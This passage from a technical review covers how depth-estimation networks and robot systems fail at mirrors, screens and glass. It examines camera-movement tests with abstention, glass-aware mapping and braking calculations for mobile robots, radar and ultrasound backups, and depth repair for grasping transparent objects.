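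### Results with and without abstention

In the main simulation, each scene was an opening, a mirror or a screen. In 62.8% of scenes, at least one movement within the 30 cm limit could reveal which of the three it was.

| Method | Scenes answered | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 100% | 33.3% |
| One fixed sideways movement | 100% | 62.2% |
| Largest total, no abstention | 100% | 70.2% |
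| Maximin, no abstention | 100% | 79.9% |
| Random movement, with abstention | 20.9% | 100% |
| Largest total, with abstention | 43.1% | 100% |
| Maximin, with abstention | 61.0% | 100% |

With abstention, the maximin version gave no wrong answers, but it also abstained on some of the other scenes where it would have guessed correctly. The version based on the largest total gave confident answers on 76.4% of the scenes that no movement could resolve, and adding abstention reduced this to zero.

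The zero result follows partly from the test's design, because the same calculation determines which scenes are unresolvable and when the program should abstain. Karim and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also added noise to the positions and depths of the points, which breaks the exact match. The version based on the largest total then answered 43.0% of scenes, got 99.6% of those answers right, and again gave no confident answers on unresolvable scenes.

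The method can still be confidently wrong about an object for which it has no model. With four explanations available, it gave a wrong answer on 56.8% of scenes with slightly to strongly curved mirrors. Adding a check that makes it abstain if every prediction is off by more than 2 px lowered this figure to 12.4%. The check caught only 4.2% of water-like surfaces, because the flat-mirror explanation usually fit their appearance well enough to pass.

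### Real camera movements

For the first real test, the team used sheets and posters that Yao and colleagues had photographed from several positions. It worked out the camera movements between the photographs and treated each as one the robot could have made. The median movement was 20 cm with a turn of 22°. There were 135 pictures, so the twelve networks gave 1,620 cases. To model a flat panel, the program fitted a plane to the depth just outside the picture.

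One movement reduced the median surface error from 4.35% to 2.98%, and the median fell for all twelve networks. The result was worse than the original depth in 9.3% of cases. The choice between a flat panel and a real scene mattered in 663 cases, where the two surfaces were more than 2% apart. The program chose correctly in 64.4% of these and mistook the depicted scene for a real one in the rest.

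This test contains no real openings, so a program that always answered "panel" would have been right every time. The test therefore can't measure how often the method would place a false wall across a doorway. The method never abstained when it could use all the available movements, so the benefit here came from the second view, not from abstention.

A robot with stereo cameras already has a second view, but the cameras may be too close together. On the 404 photographs, with cameras 6.3 cm apart, the program gave no answer in 69.8% of cases. It also had trouble with monitors that filled most of the image. They stood in front of a wall, so the plane fitted around them was behind the screen. When the program answered in these cases, it correctly chose "panel" only 2.5% of the time.

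The team then filmed one monitor and one wall mirror with a hand-held camera that had a small light attached. This test included the mirror as a third explanation. The program was right in 90.2% of 564 monitor cases and 87.7% of 324 mirror cases. The choice of movement had a large effect on the mirror:

| Rule for choosing the movement | Correct on the mirror |
|---|---|
| Maximin | 87.7% |
| Largest total separation | 86.4% |
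| Largest movement | 55.6% |
| First available frame | 37.0% |
| Random | 33.3% |

The program could choose from 33 movements. When the team limited it to 12 chosen at random, maximin's accuracy fell to 63.0%. A robot in a narrow corridor might have even fewer options. The recording also shows only one mirror. The team worked out the light's position from the same recording, although it fitted the position on one half and tested it on the other.

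The ScanNet++ videos had no labelled reflection of the person holding the camera, so the program could not tell a mirror from an opening. As the theory predicts, it abstained often (in 75.8% of cases). The share of all cases with a surface more than 10% off fell from 35.3% to 5.0%, entirely because of abstention.

That 5.0% is a share of all cases, including those without an answer. The program answered in 24.2% of cases, so about a fifth of its answers were still wrong by more than 10%, compared with about two thirds for Metric3D Large. The program answered only where all its explanations gave nearly the same surface, but it derived all of them from the same network's depth. If that depth is wrong both on the mirror and around it, the explanations can all give nearly the same wrong surface.

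The program also discarded many usable depths by abstaining. In about 60% of the cases where it abstained, the original depth was within 10% of the true surface.

### The limit for glass doors

Camera movement is much less useful at a glass door. In the team's basic model, the background appears to move the same way behind a flat pane as it does behind an opening, so no camera movement can distinguish the two. When the simulation included panes as a fourth explanation, the program abstained on every pane and every opening. A robot that stopped whenever the program abstained would avoid the glass door, but it would also stop at every open doorway.

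Real glass also reflects a little light. The team added this to the simulation by letting a marker appear in the pane if the glass's reflectance multiplied by the marker's contrast was at least 2%. The table gives the share of scenes that the program answered, always correctly:

| True explanation | Pane without reflections | Pane with weak reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0% | 44.1% |
| Screen | 68.3% | 69.9% |
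| Mirror | 69.3% | 25.2% |
| Pane | 0% | 22.7% |

Weak reflections helped with openings and panes but made mirrors harder to identify, because a reflected marker could now come from either a mirror or a pane. The program can distinguish them only if some markers have high contrast and others low. Glass that reflects 8% of light shows a marker with a contrast of 0.5 (0.08 × 0.5 = 4%) but hides one with a contrast of 0.1 (0.8%), while a mirror shows both. If all the markers have the same contrast, the pane shows either all of them, like a mirror, or none, like an opening. When the team gave every marker the same contrast of 0.25 or more, the program could not identify any panes.

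This standard is too strict for avoiding collisions. A robot does not need to know whether it is facing a pane or a mirror, because either one in the same place would block it. Suppose the robot carries a lamp and moves sideways in front of the glass door. In the image, the wall behind the door shifts by 18.7 px, but the lamp's faint reflection stays in place. An open doorway would show no such reflection, so the robot could stop without telling glass from mirror. Karim and colleagues used a real light only with the mirror, where the reflection is much stronger. On glass, a bright background could hide the reflection.

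### Other ways to detect failures

The team also compared its method with simpler ways to detect a wrong depth. One runs the network on a second view and checks whether the two depth maps agree. Disagreement between them predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.62 on printed sheets and 0.56 on posters, where 0.5 is chance. Disagreement among all twelve networks did about as well, at 0.62 and 0.60. Even networks with different designs therefore often made similar mistakes on these pictures, and their agreement was weak evidence that the depth was right.

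A trained classifier did better, using about ten measurements, including the network's confidence, how much its depth estimates changed when the image was altered, and the texture of the region. The classifier also needed the picture's location. Its AUROC was 0.891 on a network absent from its training data and 0.859 when both the network and the scenes were new. When scored only on sheets or only on posters, however, it reached only about 0.70. Failures were five times as common on posters as on monitors, so a classifier could get a high overall score largely by recognising the type of picture.

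An object detector can find that region. The team used OWLv2, a general-purpose detector, and replaced the depth of every region it flagged with a plane fitted to the surroundings. On the stereo photographs, this made the surface's depth less accurate in 52.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% for Intervene3D. But Intervene3D abstained in most of these cases, which left the original depth unchanged. The test with larger camera movements is a fairer comparison because Intervene3D almost never abstained. The detector made the depth worse in 25.8% of those cases and Intervene3D in 9.3%, and their median errors were almost the same.

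### Training networks on painted illusions

Nguyen and colleagues tried to correct the illusion through training instead of moving the camera. They collected 468 photographs of painted illusions, which give 1,872 pairs of a full image and a crop. A painted road or wall should be nearly flat, so they scored 17 released networks by the sharpest bends in the estimated surface, where lower is better. The scores ranged from 460 for the smallest version of the original Depth Anything to 2,083 for DepthFM. The largest Depth Anything V2 scored 995.

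The team then fine-tuned that network to flatten the marked illusions while keeping its original depth estimates elsewhere. Its score fell by 94%, to 59. On Yao and colleagues' pictures, its average disparity error was 1.75 px, compared with 5.81 px for the ordinary Depth Anything V2 and 1.62 px for RAFT-Stereo.

A low score does not prove that a network has learned to recognise illusions. Cruder fine-tuning reached an even lower score of 28, but the network then ordered only 58.5% of point pairs correctly on a general depth test, compared with 96.1% for the team's method. A painted hole and a real one can also look the same in close view, so a network that learns to predict a flat surface for the first might do the same for the second. Nguyen and colleagues have not yet tested real potholes or kerbs, and their images do not cover glass, reflections or textureless surfaces.

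### Models that receive misleading depth

A wrong depth map can also mislead a system that has the colour image for comparison. *When Depth Lies* introduces MIRA-Bench, a set of 14,140 questions about 1,011 images of mirrors and other reflective surfaces, each with a depth map. The best vision-language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 40.1% of the questions correctly. People scored 85.0% with the colour images alone and 90.7% when they also had the depth maps.

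One task is to judge whether moving in a given direction would risk a collision. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, got 52.6% of these questions right from the colour image alone but only 36.0% when also given the depth map, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. On 10,000 questions about scenes without reflections, adding depth lowered its accuracy by only about half a percentage point, so the extra input alone probably did not cause the larger drop. Across all MIRA-Bench questions, however, depth made little difference to the model's accuracy, and people did slightly better on the collision questions when they had the depth map.

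Mirrors also cause problems for robot policies, which choose movements from camera images and need not produce a depth map. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, placed mirrors near simulated robot arms. The average success rates of the five policies tested fell by 10.8 to 56.7 percentage points, and some arms reached for reflected objects. On a real arm, the success rate of the policy π0.5 fell from 77.5% to 52.5% beside an upright mirror and to 27.5% on a mirrored table. The team also tested two of the simulated policies with plain panels of the same shape in place of the upright mirrors. In at least half of the failures that occurred only with the mirror, the arm touched neither the mirror nor the panel, so the mirror's physical presence does not fully explain them.

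## Mobile robots facing glass walls

A mobile robot usually merges many depth maps into one lasting map and plans a path through the parts that appear empty. A wrong depth on glass can therefore affect its movements even after the camera has turned away.

### From depth to free space

Such a map is usually an occupancy grid, which divides space into cells and stores the probability that each one contains a surface. For each pixel, the mapping program follows the camera ray outwards. It lowers the probability of every cell the ray crosses before the estimated depth and raises the probability of the cell at that depth. It leaves the cells beyond unchanged because the camera cannot see them.

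Most programs store p as log-odds, L = log(p/(1 − p)), so that they can update a cell by addition. Suppose an unseen cell starts at L = 0, a ray that ends in it adds 0.85 and a ray that passes through it subtracts 0.4. After five frames, the cell that contains the glass door has one of these values:

| Depth at the pane | L | Probability that the cell is occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m (correct) | 4.25 | 99% |
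| None (a hole) | 0 | 50% |
| 4.5 m (the wall) | −2 | 12% |

A hole in the depth map leaves the cell unknown, and a cautious planner avoids unknown cells. A depth of 4.5 m wrongly marks the cell as free. The network would then have to return the correct depth in three more frames before the cell counted as more likely occupied than empty.

*GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts a map as correct if it has no misses and no spills. A miss is a cell that contains glass but isn't marked as occupied, which can cause a collision. A spill is a cell that contains no surface but isn't marked as free, which blocks a route the robot could have used.

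### A braking rule

Suppose the robot now approaches the door at 1.5 m/s. This is a realistic speed, since PolyU's *Autonomous Mobile Robot (AMR)* page lists a top speed of 2.0 m/s for the MiR250, a transport robot. The robot takes 0.2 s to react and then slows at 1.5 m/s², so its stopping distance is

s = 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05 m.

A simple rule is to brake as soon as the estimated distance minus a safety margin m is no more than s. The network states a standard deviation of 0.15 m, which can be this small if its training labels agreed on the background, and the designer sets the margin at three deviations, or 0.45 m. With the correct depth, the robot would brake 1.5 m from the door. But the wall stays 3 m behind the pane throughout the approach, so the estimate is always 3 m too long:

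| True distance to the pane | Estimated distance | Estimate minus margin | Does the robot brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 m | 4.50 m | 4.05 m | No |
| 1.05 m (last chance to stop) | 4.05 m | 3.60 m | No |
| 0 m (contact) | 3.00 m | 2.55 m | No |

If the depth estimate is too long by e, a robot with stopping distance s and safety margin m starts to brake at a true distance of s + m − e. It stops in time only if the margin is at least as large as the error (m ≥ e). With a margin of 2.5 m, the robot would start to brake 0.55 m from the door and hit it at about 1.2 m/s. With any margin below 1.95 m, it would hit the door before it started to brake.

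In this case, the margin would have to be 20 times the stated deviation. With that margin, the robot would stop 3 m too early at every ordinary wall whose depth estimate has the same stated deviation.

The condition also applies to a safety filter, a program that checks each command and replaces any that would cause a collision. If the filter uses the same depth estimates, it calculates 3.6 m of usable space at the last moment when the robot could still stop, and lets the command through. A proof that the filter prevents collisions does not apply here, because it assumes that the depth error stays within the margin.

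### Aligning a monocular network with a depth camera

One remedy is to correct the depth before it reaches the map. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation*, combine a depth camera, which measures in metres but fails on glass, with a monocular network such as Depth Anything 3, which often gets the shape of the glass right but not the scale. They convert the network's relative depth d to metres with αd + β, using one α and one β for the whole image. The difficulty is to find these two numbers when some of the camera's readings are wrong. The method is a variant of RANSAC, a standard way of fitting data that contain gross errors:

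1. Divide the image into a grid of patches.
2. Pick a few random pixels in one patch and find the α and β that best fit the camera's depth there.
3. Apply this pair to the whole image and add up the absolute differences from the camera's depth.
4. Repeat this many times in every patch and keep the pair with the smallest total.

Suppose the true depths are 1 m at the floor, 1.5 m at the door frame, 2 m at the poster, 2.5 m at the side wall and 1.5 m at the pane. The network's relative depths are exactly half these values, and the camera is right everywhere except at the pane, where it reads 4.5 m. A least-squares fit to all five pixels gives α = 1.08 and β = 1.38, which puts the pane at 2.19 m. The fitted depths differ from the camera's readings by a total of 4.6 m. A fit to a patch without glass gives α = 2 and β = 0, which puts the pane at 1.5 m. The total difference is now 3 m, all of it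 at the pane, so the method keeps the second pair.

To test the method, the team built GlassRecon, a set of 917 indoor images. People marked points on the frame or another reliable surface in the same plane as the glass, and a program fitted a plane to those points to get the depth of the glass. The team classed 316 images as hard because the depth camera's own relative error exceeded 0.03.

| Method | Relative error, easy images | Relative error, hard images | Delta-1, hard images |
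|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything 3, fitted to all pixels | 0.061 | 0.323 | 65.1% |
| Depth Anything 3, local fit | 0.055 | 0.172 | 88.3% |
| MoGe, local fit | 0.055 | 0.309 | 79.0% |
| Depth Anything V2, local fit | 0.100 | 0.269 | 84.9% |
| MoGe-2, predicts metres directly | 0.229 | 0.262 | 52.4% |
| PriorDA, refines the camera's depth | 0.037 | 0.381 | 72.4% |

The local fit nearly halved Depth Anything 3's error on hard images. PriorDA did best on easy images, but its estimates on hard ones stayed close to the camera's false readings.

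These scores cover whole images, so they do not show how accurate the depth of the glass is. Outside the glass, the reference is the camera's own depth, so the uncorrected depth has an error of at most 0.03 on easy images, compared with 0.055 for the corrected depth. Part of that gap may arise because the reference includes the camera's noise, but the gap is still a reason to correct only the regions where glass is likely.

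### Two ways the alignment fails

Zheng and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In one, the monocular network itself predicts the depth of the wall behind the glass, and rescaling still leaves the pane at that depth, 4.5 m.

In the other case, the camera returns valid-looking background depths over most of the image, and these dominate the fit. Suppose the pane fills 60% of the image and the camera reports depths 3 m behind it. The correct fit differs from the camera's depths by 3 m on those pixels, which averages 1.8 m over the whole image. A fit that adds 3 m to every depth matches the camera on the pane and differs by 3 m on the other 40%, which averages 1.2 m, so the method selects it. Holes in the depth map would do less harm because they add no false depths to the fit.

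This second failure becomes more likely as the robot gets closer. A 0.9 m wide door spans 420 px in the robot's image at 1.5 m and 1,260 px at 0.5 m.

The method gives no uncertainty estimate, although the team suggests adding one. A program could compare the aligned depth with the camera's. When the alignment succeeds, the two differ by 3 m at the pane, which is a useful sign of glass. If the network estimates the depth of the scene behind the pane instead, both depths are 4.5 m and the comparison gives no warning. If false readings dominate the fit, the two depths match at the pane but differ by 3 m nearly everywhere else, which should at least reveal a bad fit.

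The team also mapped two campus lobbies from iPhone recordings and planned paths through one of them, though no robot drove these paths. On the map built from raw depth, the path went through glass doors because the depth data had holes there, which the planner treated as open space. The path on the corrected map avoided the doors. A hole is therefore safer than a false depth only if the map distinguishes unknown cells from free ones.

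### A comparison on recorded robot drives

Guo and colleagues tested the same method on recordings from a moving robot. The robot carried a laser scanner and a panoramic camera through nine scenes with glass walls, doors and balustrades, covering 2.1 km in just over an hour. The team marked the glass by hand and ran each method on the recordings.

GlassGuard relies on the frames around glass panes. A segmentation network marks the glass in the image, and a program searches the laser points for posts and rails and constructs possible panes from them. It rejects a pane whose direction doesn't fit the edges of the glass in the image. Later it deletes panes that cross floor the robot has seen to be walkable, or that drift away from the glass in the image as the robot moves.

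MonoGlass3D, another method in the comparison, is a network that estimates the plane of the glass from one image. In the table, cells are 1 m wide unless noted. "Early" means the method mapped the glass while the robot was at least 5 m away, and "nearby" means within 2 m of the robot.

| Method | Glass mapped early | Nearby glass on the current map | Same, with 0.5 m cells | False occupied cells per frame | Time per frame |
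|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoGlass3D | 34.6% | 98.1% | 84.2% | 290.2 | 0.13 s |
| Zheng and colleagues' method | 28.0% | 83.1% | 63.9% | 85.4 | 3.6 s |
| GlassGuard, same camera view | 68.8% | 84.4% | 70.1% | 16.7 | 0.74 s |
| GlassGuard, panoramic view | 71.4% | 89.1% | 81.3% | 15.3 | 0.73 s |

MonoGlass3D covers nearby glass best, but largely because it marks so much space as occupied. In the team's examples, its false walls shortened the robot's planned paths or removed them. Zheng and colleagues' method may have been at a disadvantage because they developed it for depth cameras and it used laser points here.

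The coverage figures for nearby glass are generous because a pane counts as mapped if the map marks its cell or a neighbouring one. With 1 m cells, the pane's mapped position can be off by a metre, which exceeds the 0.45 m margin in the braking example.

At 1.5 m/s, the robot would travel 5.4 m while the test laptop processed one frame with Zheng and colleagues' method, compared with 1.1 m for GlassGuard. GlassGuard can also mistakenly delete a pane it has already mapped. Deleted panes were missing from the map for a median of two to five frames, or roughly 1.5 to 3.7 s, and the robot can travel about 2 m in even the shorter time.

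Guo and colleagues show planned paths that avoid the mapped glass, but they did not count collisions or treat these examples as a measure of navigation success.

### Marking glass and filling holes

Zheng and colleagues sample pixels without checking whether they show glass. *SILICA* (R, Verma and colleagues, 2026) adapts a diffusion model, a network developed to generate images, to mark the pixels that show glass and estimate depth together. In the example where the pane fills 60% of the image, a program could use those marks to leave the false readings out of the fit, and the correct α and β would easily fit best. SILICA still needs images from a depth camera, as well as colour images, to produce its glass-aware 3D points.

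In *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the holes in depth maps to train LingBot-Depth, a network from Ant Group's robotics unit Robbyant. The network receives the whole colour image but only part of the camera's depth map, and it learns to predict the complete map. During training, they always hide patches with no valid readings and hide partly valid ones with a probability of 75%. They then hide random valid patches until 60–90% of the depth is missing. When the trained network corrects a real depth map, only the invalid readings are hidden.

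At the glass door, this helps the robot if the camera returned a hole, because the network can infer the pane from its frame. If the camera returned 4.5 m, the reading counts as valid and the network uses it as input. Filling a hole can also be risky. The planner might have avoided the hole, but if the network fills it with the depth of the wall, the map gains false free space.

The training labels may encourage this mistake. For about two million real captures, the labels come from a stereo network, and the team removed depths that failed a left-right check. On most of a clear pane, a match on the wall behind the glass passes that check, so the wall's depth can remain as the label.

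*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-Depth 2.0, which uses a new image encoder and 150 million training samples. Its examples include windows and a glass balustrade where the camera returned no depth, and the network filled these areas with flat, stable surfaces. This is good evidence that the network can fill in missing depth, but not that it can correct readings that falsely give the depth of the background behind the glass. On 1,751 of the team's own images, taken with various types of depth camera, version 2.0 was usually more accurate than the original. With the D455 camera, for example, 93.0% of its pixels were within a factor of 1.05 of the reference depth, compared with 87.7% for the original. But the reference depths, like the training labels, came from a stereo network, so the two could share errors on glass.

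In *Glass crashes slashed?*, Cao (2026) reports Robbyant's claim that its new model can help robots perceive glass and mirrors accurately. The two LingBot papers test depth accuracy, camera tracking and grasping, but neither counts a mobile robot's collisions.

### Robot trials and makers' warnings

In *RGB versus Early-Fusion RGB-D Glass Segmentation*, Amasiatu and Ameen drove a Pioneer P3-DX robot at glass. They trained two versions of a small segmentation network to mark glass, one using colour images alone and the other using colour and raw depth. The robot stopped when the network marked more than a set share of the central third of the image as glass. A separate stop based on measured distance stayed active throughout.

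| Required share of glass | Glass stops, colour alone | Glass stops, colour and depth |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 35% | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 40% | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 60% | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

The distance stop ended the two runs in which the second network did not trigger, and the robot never touched the glass. In ten runs without glass, neither network stopped the robot for it. Adding raw depth also lowered the share of glass pixels found in 609 test images from 83.8% to 80.8%. Depth maps can still contain useful clues. Lin, Yeung and colleagues observe in *Leveraging RGB-D Data with Cross-Modal Context Mining for Glass Surface Detection* that glass often leaves blank regions in them. Amasiatu and Ameen suggest telling the network which depth readings are valid.

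The rule does not require the distance to the glass, but it depends on how large the glass appears. A large glass wall could stop the robot from far away, while a narrow pane might not trigger the rule until the robot is very close. The trial is also small, and five successes in five runs are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 55%. The study does not name the sensor behind the distance stop, so the two rescues are not evidence for any particular backup.

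MiR's *General safety precautions* warn that the robot cannot reliably detect glass or reflective walls and obstacles, and advise customers to install physical barriers or obstacles that its sensors can detect. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot maps its surroundings with five stereo cameras, according to the company's *put it in context with visual foundation models*. The company's *Hazard Avoidance* page cautions that Spot might miss glass walls. Users can mark these walls as hazards, but the page stresses that this function is not a safety system. Emesent's *Limitations & Safety* page also lists glass and clear objects among the limits of equipment mounted on Spot.

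These warnings do not mention blank walls, which a laser scanner can measure because it needs no texture. Some makers have started to add glass detection. Brain Corp's *BrainOS® feature spotlight* (2025) advertises it for two floor-cleaning robots but specifies framed glass, which suggests that frameless panes are still harder to detect.

### Radar, ultrasound and touch

A sensor that does not use light can help detect a false depth estimate. *GlassFormer* (Grover, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) pairs a depth camera with a small 60.5 GHz radar. Glass has a relative permittivity ε of about 6 to 8 at that frequency, so its front surface reflects ((√ε − 1)/(√ε + 1))², or about 18–23%, of the power of a wave that arrives straight on. This is several times the fraction of visible light that it reflects.

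The program marks a pixel as possible glass if the camera returns no depth there or a depth that exceeds the radar's by more than a set tolerance. At the glass door, the radar measures 1.5 m and the camera 4.5 m, so the program marks the pane as possible glass. This check doesn't use the network's uncertainty estimate, so it can catch errors made with high confidence.

The radar gives only one distance, that of the strongest echo, within a beam about 40° wide. At 1.5 m, the beam is 1.1 m across. If the door is open and 0.9 m wide, the strongest echo may come from its frame, and the program would then mark the open doorway as glass. Grover and colleagues therefore treat the radar's result as a hint for a segmentation network, which can learn to ignore it. They scored the overlap between marked and true regions, where 1 is perfect:

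| Method | Well-lit images | Low-light images |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and depth rule alone | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Network with colour images alone | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Network with the radar hint | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The radar hardly mattered in good light but helped in the dark, where the combined result was still far from reliable.

Ultrasound also reflects off glass. Grover and colleagues note that ultrasonic sensors can confirm the presence of glass at short range but have poor spatial resolution and are sensitive to noise. *Saranga* (2026) tests ultrasound on palm-sized drones and includes an obstacle course with taut walls of clear plastic film less than 0.02 mm thick.

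Camera data can erase an obstacle from the map after an ultrasonic sensor has detected it. Two ultrasonic readings of the pane would raise its cell's log-odds of being occupied to L = 1.7, but five camera frames with a depth of 4.5 m, which is beyond the pane, would lower L to −0.3. A designer can prevent this by keeping ultrasonic obstacles in a separate layer that the camera cannot clear.

A touch sensor is simple, but it detects glass only on contact. If the bumper yields by 5 cm, the robot in the example can stop within that distance only when moving slower than about 0.19 m/s. Touch is therefore a last resort for a fast robot, but a slow robot can deliberately touch a surface to check for glass. Guo and colleagues cite a drone that confirms suspected glass by touching it.

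### Slower speeds and false stops

Driving slowly does not correct the depth estimate. At 0.5 m/s, the stopping distance falls to 0.18 m, but an error of 3 m still exceeds the margin, so the robot still hits the door. The impact has a ninth of the energy, but the trip takes three times as long.

Lower speed helps more when the robot also has a short-range sensor. If an ultrasonic sensor first detects the glass at half a metre, the robot can stop in time from speeds up to about 0.96 m/s.

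The robot could also treat all suspected glass as solid, following the earlier rule that even a 1% chance of a pane can justify stopping. But a robot may pass far more open doorways than closed glass doors, so even a low rate of false alarms can cause many unnecessary stops. Amasiatu and Ameen's ten runs without a false stop are compatible with an actual false-alarm rate as high as 26%. At that rate, a robot that passes 200 open doorways a day would stop at about 50 of them.

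A robot loses less time if it responds to suspected glass by slowing down while its short-range sensor checks for an obstacle. Covering the last 2 m at 0.96 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s takes about 0.75 s longer, not counting the time needed to change speed. Doing this at all 200 doorways would add two and a half minutes a day, but it protects the robot only if the short-range sensor detects the glass every time.

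## Robot arms handling glass and metal objects

A mobile robot can often tolerate a depth error of 3 cm, but the same error can cause a robot arm's grasp to fail. An arm also needs accurate depth to avoid hitting the many small objects around the one it is grasping.

### How an arm uses depth

A program first turns the depth map into a point cloud, a set of 3D points with one for each pixel that has a depth. A second program proposes grasps, each specifying the gripper's position, its direction and how far it should open.

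Suppose the front of a clear glass bottle is 50 cm from a camera on the arm's wrist. The gripper has 5 cm fingers and approaches from the same direction. The fingertips should stop 4 cm beyond the front of the bottle, which leaves the gripper's palm 1 cm short of the glass. If the depth estimate is 3 cm too long, the planned position puts the palm 2 cm inside the bottle, and the gripper knocks it over.

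To check a path, a planner can cover the arm with imaginary spheres and make sure that none of them comes too close to a point in the cloud. Suppose the bottle is 7 cm wide and a wall stands behind it, 80 cm from the camera. A sphere with a radius of 6 cm covers the gripper, and the planner adds a margin of 2 cm. The shortest path would take the sphere's centre through the middle of the bottle. Leaving the table aside, the planner finds:

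| Depth at the bottle | Nearest point to the sphere's centre | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm (correct) | 3.5 cm | Rejects the path, because 3.5 cm is less than 8 cm |
| 80 cm (the wall) | 26.5 cm | Accepts the path |
| None (a hole) | 27 cm | Accepts the path |

The wrong depth makes occupied space look free, as it did at the glass door. The safety margin would have to exceed 20 cm to prevent the collision, but a margin that large would keep the gripper away from the table. The hole in the depth data is just as dangerous here, because a plain point cloud doesn't distinguish unseen space from empty space.

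### Arm trials that count collisions

Two studies from 2026 measured how often an arm avoided obstacles. *Robo3R* (2026) compares a depth camera with a network that reconstructs the scene's geometry in a single pass. With the depth camera, the arm avoided ordinary obstacles in all five trials, but transparent or reflective obstacles in only two of five, and thin ones also in two of five. With the network, it avoided ordinary and thin obstacles in all five trials of each, and transparent or reflective ones in four of five. The network's lead on transparent and reflective obstacles fits the bottle example, but if the two methods were equally good on them, chance alone would produce a lead this large about a quarter of the time.

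The system in *From Transparent Labware Segmentation to Collision Avoidance* (2026) depends less on exact depth. It marks laboratory glassware in the image, estimates each object's centre from several views and plans around a deliberately conservative model of the object. A real arm using the system avoided collisions 93.3% of the time.

Several views help because the outline of a glass object can be visible even where its measured depth is wrong. Lines of sight from two camera positions through the middle of the outline cross near the object's centre. The cautious model allows for the remaining error. If the planner treats the 7 cm bottle as a cylinder 12 cm wide, the estimated centre can be off by 2.5 cm before any glass sticks out of the cylinder. But such a model is too crude for grasping, and according to the study, the system does not yet support fine manipulation.

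### ClearGrasp and the first repairs

A robot arm has to locate an object's actual surface to grasp it, so other researchers have tried to repair the depth map. ClearGrasp, by Sajjan and colleagues, was an early method. As Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Seeing Glass*, it discards all the camera's depth readings on a transparent object, predicts the directions and edges of the object's surfaces, and calculates a depth map that fits them. Discarding every reading removes the false ones, as long as the program has marked the whole object as transparent.

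Xu and colleagues argue that the distorted readings contain useful information, and they designed a network to use it. On ClearGrasp's images, a version of their network had a root-mean-square error of 11 mm on familiar objects, compared with 41 mm for ClearGrasp. On new objects, the errors were 32 mm and 44 mm. This version left out the module that reconstructs an object's shape from its distorted points, so the comparison doesn't test that module.

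The team also labelled images of real glass without relying on the depth camera's readings. A robot arm moved the camera around glass beakers and flasks, and printed markers showed where each object stood. A program then placed a 3D model of the object there and calculated its true depth. This produced 14,659 labelled images.

### Starting from disagreement

*UA-Depth* describes a network that repairs a depth camera's map and also gives an uncertainty for every pixel. Depth Anything V2 provides a second depth estimate from the colour image. This estimate has no scale, so the program multiplies it by a factor that fits the camera's readings, giving less weight to readings that disagree strongly with it. Where the camera returned a depth D_cam, the program keeps it as the starting depth. If the rescaled monocular depth is D_mono, the starting uncertainty is

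U₀ = |D_mono − D_cam| / D_mono.

In a hole, the starting depth is D_mono and U₀ is 1. At the bottle, this gives:

| Camera | Monocular network | Starting depth | Starting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 50 cm | 50 cm | 0 |
| 80 cm | 50 cm | 80 cm | 0.6 |
| Hole | 50 cm | 50 cm | 1 |
| 80 cm | 80 cm | 80 cm | 0 |

As with the glass door, comparing the two sources reveals the false reading in the second row but not the one in the last row, where both give the depth of the wall. Depth Anything V2 sometimes makes this mistake, returning the depth of the background instead of the glass.

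### Refining depth and uncertainty together

The network then corrects the depth and the uncertainty in five rounds. In each round, it uses the current uncertainty to compute two sets of weights between 0 and 1, one for scaling the features from the camera's depth map and one for scaling those from the colour image. It then uses the scaled features to update the depth and the uncertainty, and the new uncertainty determines the weights for the next round. At the bottle, a high uncertainty could lead the network to rely less on the camera's 80 cm and more on the image.

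The loss for the uncertainty U is

0.5 × E/U² + 0.2 × log U,

where E is the absolute depth error in metres plus a penalty for wrong changes in depth between neighbouring pixels. Like the Gaussian loss, it makes both unreported errors and needless uncertainty costly. For a given E, it is lowest at U = √(5E). Ignoring the second part of E, an error of 1 cm gives a U of 0.22 and an error of 30 cm gives 1.22. An error 30 times as large therefore raises U only about 5.5 times, and U is not a distance in metres. A separate loss trains the depth, so raising the uncertainty does not excuse a depth error.

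Two of the three training sets are computer-generated, which makes it possible to label the glass itself instead of the background. However, the network models aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty, because it is a single network with fixed weights. An unfamiliar kind of object therefore may not raise U.

### How well the uncertainty ranks errors

The team tested the network on eight datasets it had not trained on. The table shows results for four of them, scored on object pixels only, with the rank correlation between uncertainty and error.

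| Dataset | Depth within a factor of 1.05 | AUSE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMMER (household objects) | 83.0% | 0.00105 | 0.43 |
| TransCG (transparent and glossy objects) | 89.7% | 0.00060 | 0.57 |
| ROBI (reflective industrial parts) | 99.1% | 0.00028 | 0.47 |
| GraspNet-Trans (computer-generated glass and shiny objects) | 67.2% | – | 0.67 |

The AUSE values look excellent partly because the depth errors are small, and they may also be on a different scale from those in earlier studies. In another test on HAMMER, AUSE and AURG add up to 0.0022, which is what a perfect ordering would gain over random removal. That is only 8% of the mean relative error of 0.0285. A perfect ordering should gain far more, because the errors vary widely within the images, with a root-mean-square error of 31 mm against a mean of 17 mm. The rank correlations suggest a useful but imperfect warning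 of depth errors.

The results on ROBI show that metal can be easier to handle than glass. The camera returned no depth at 46.8% of pixels on the metal objects, but its remaining readings were fairly accurate, so the network mostly had to fill in the missing depth.

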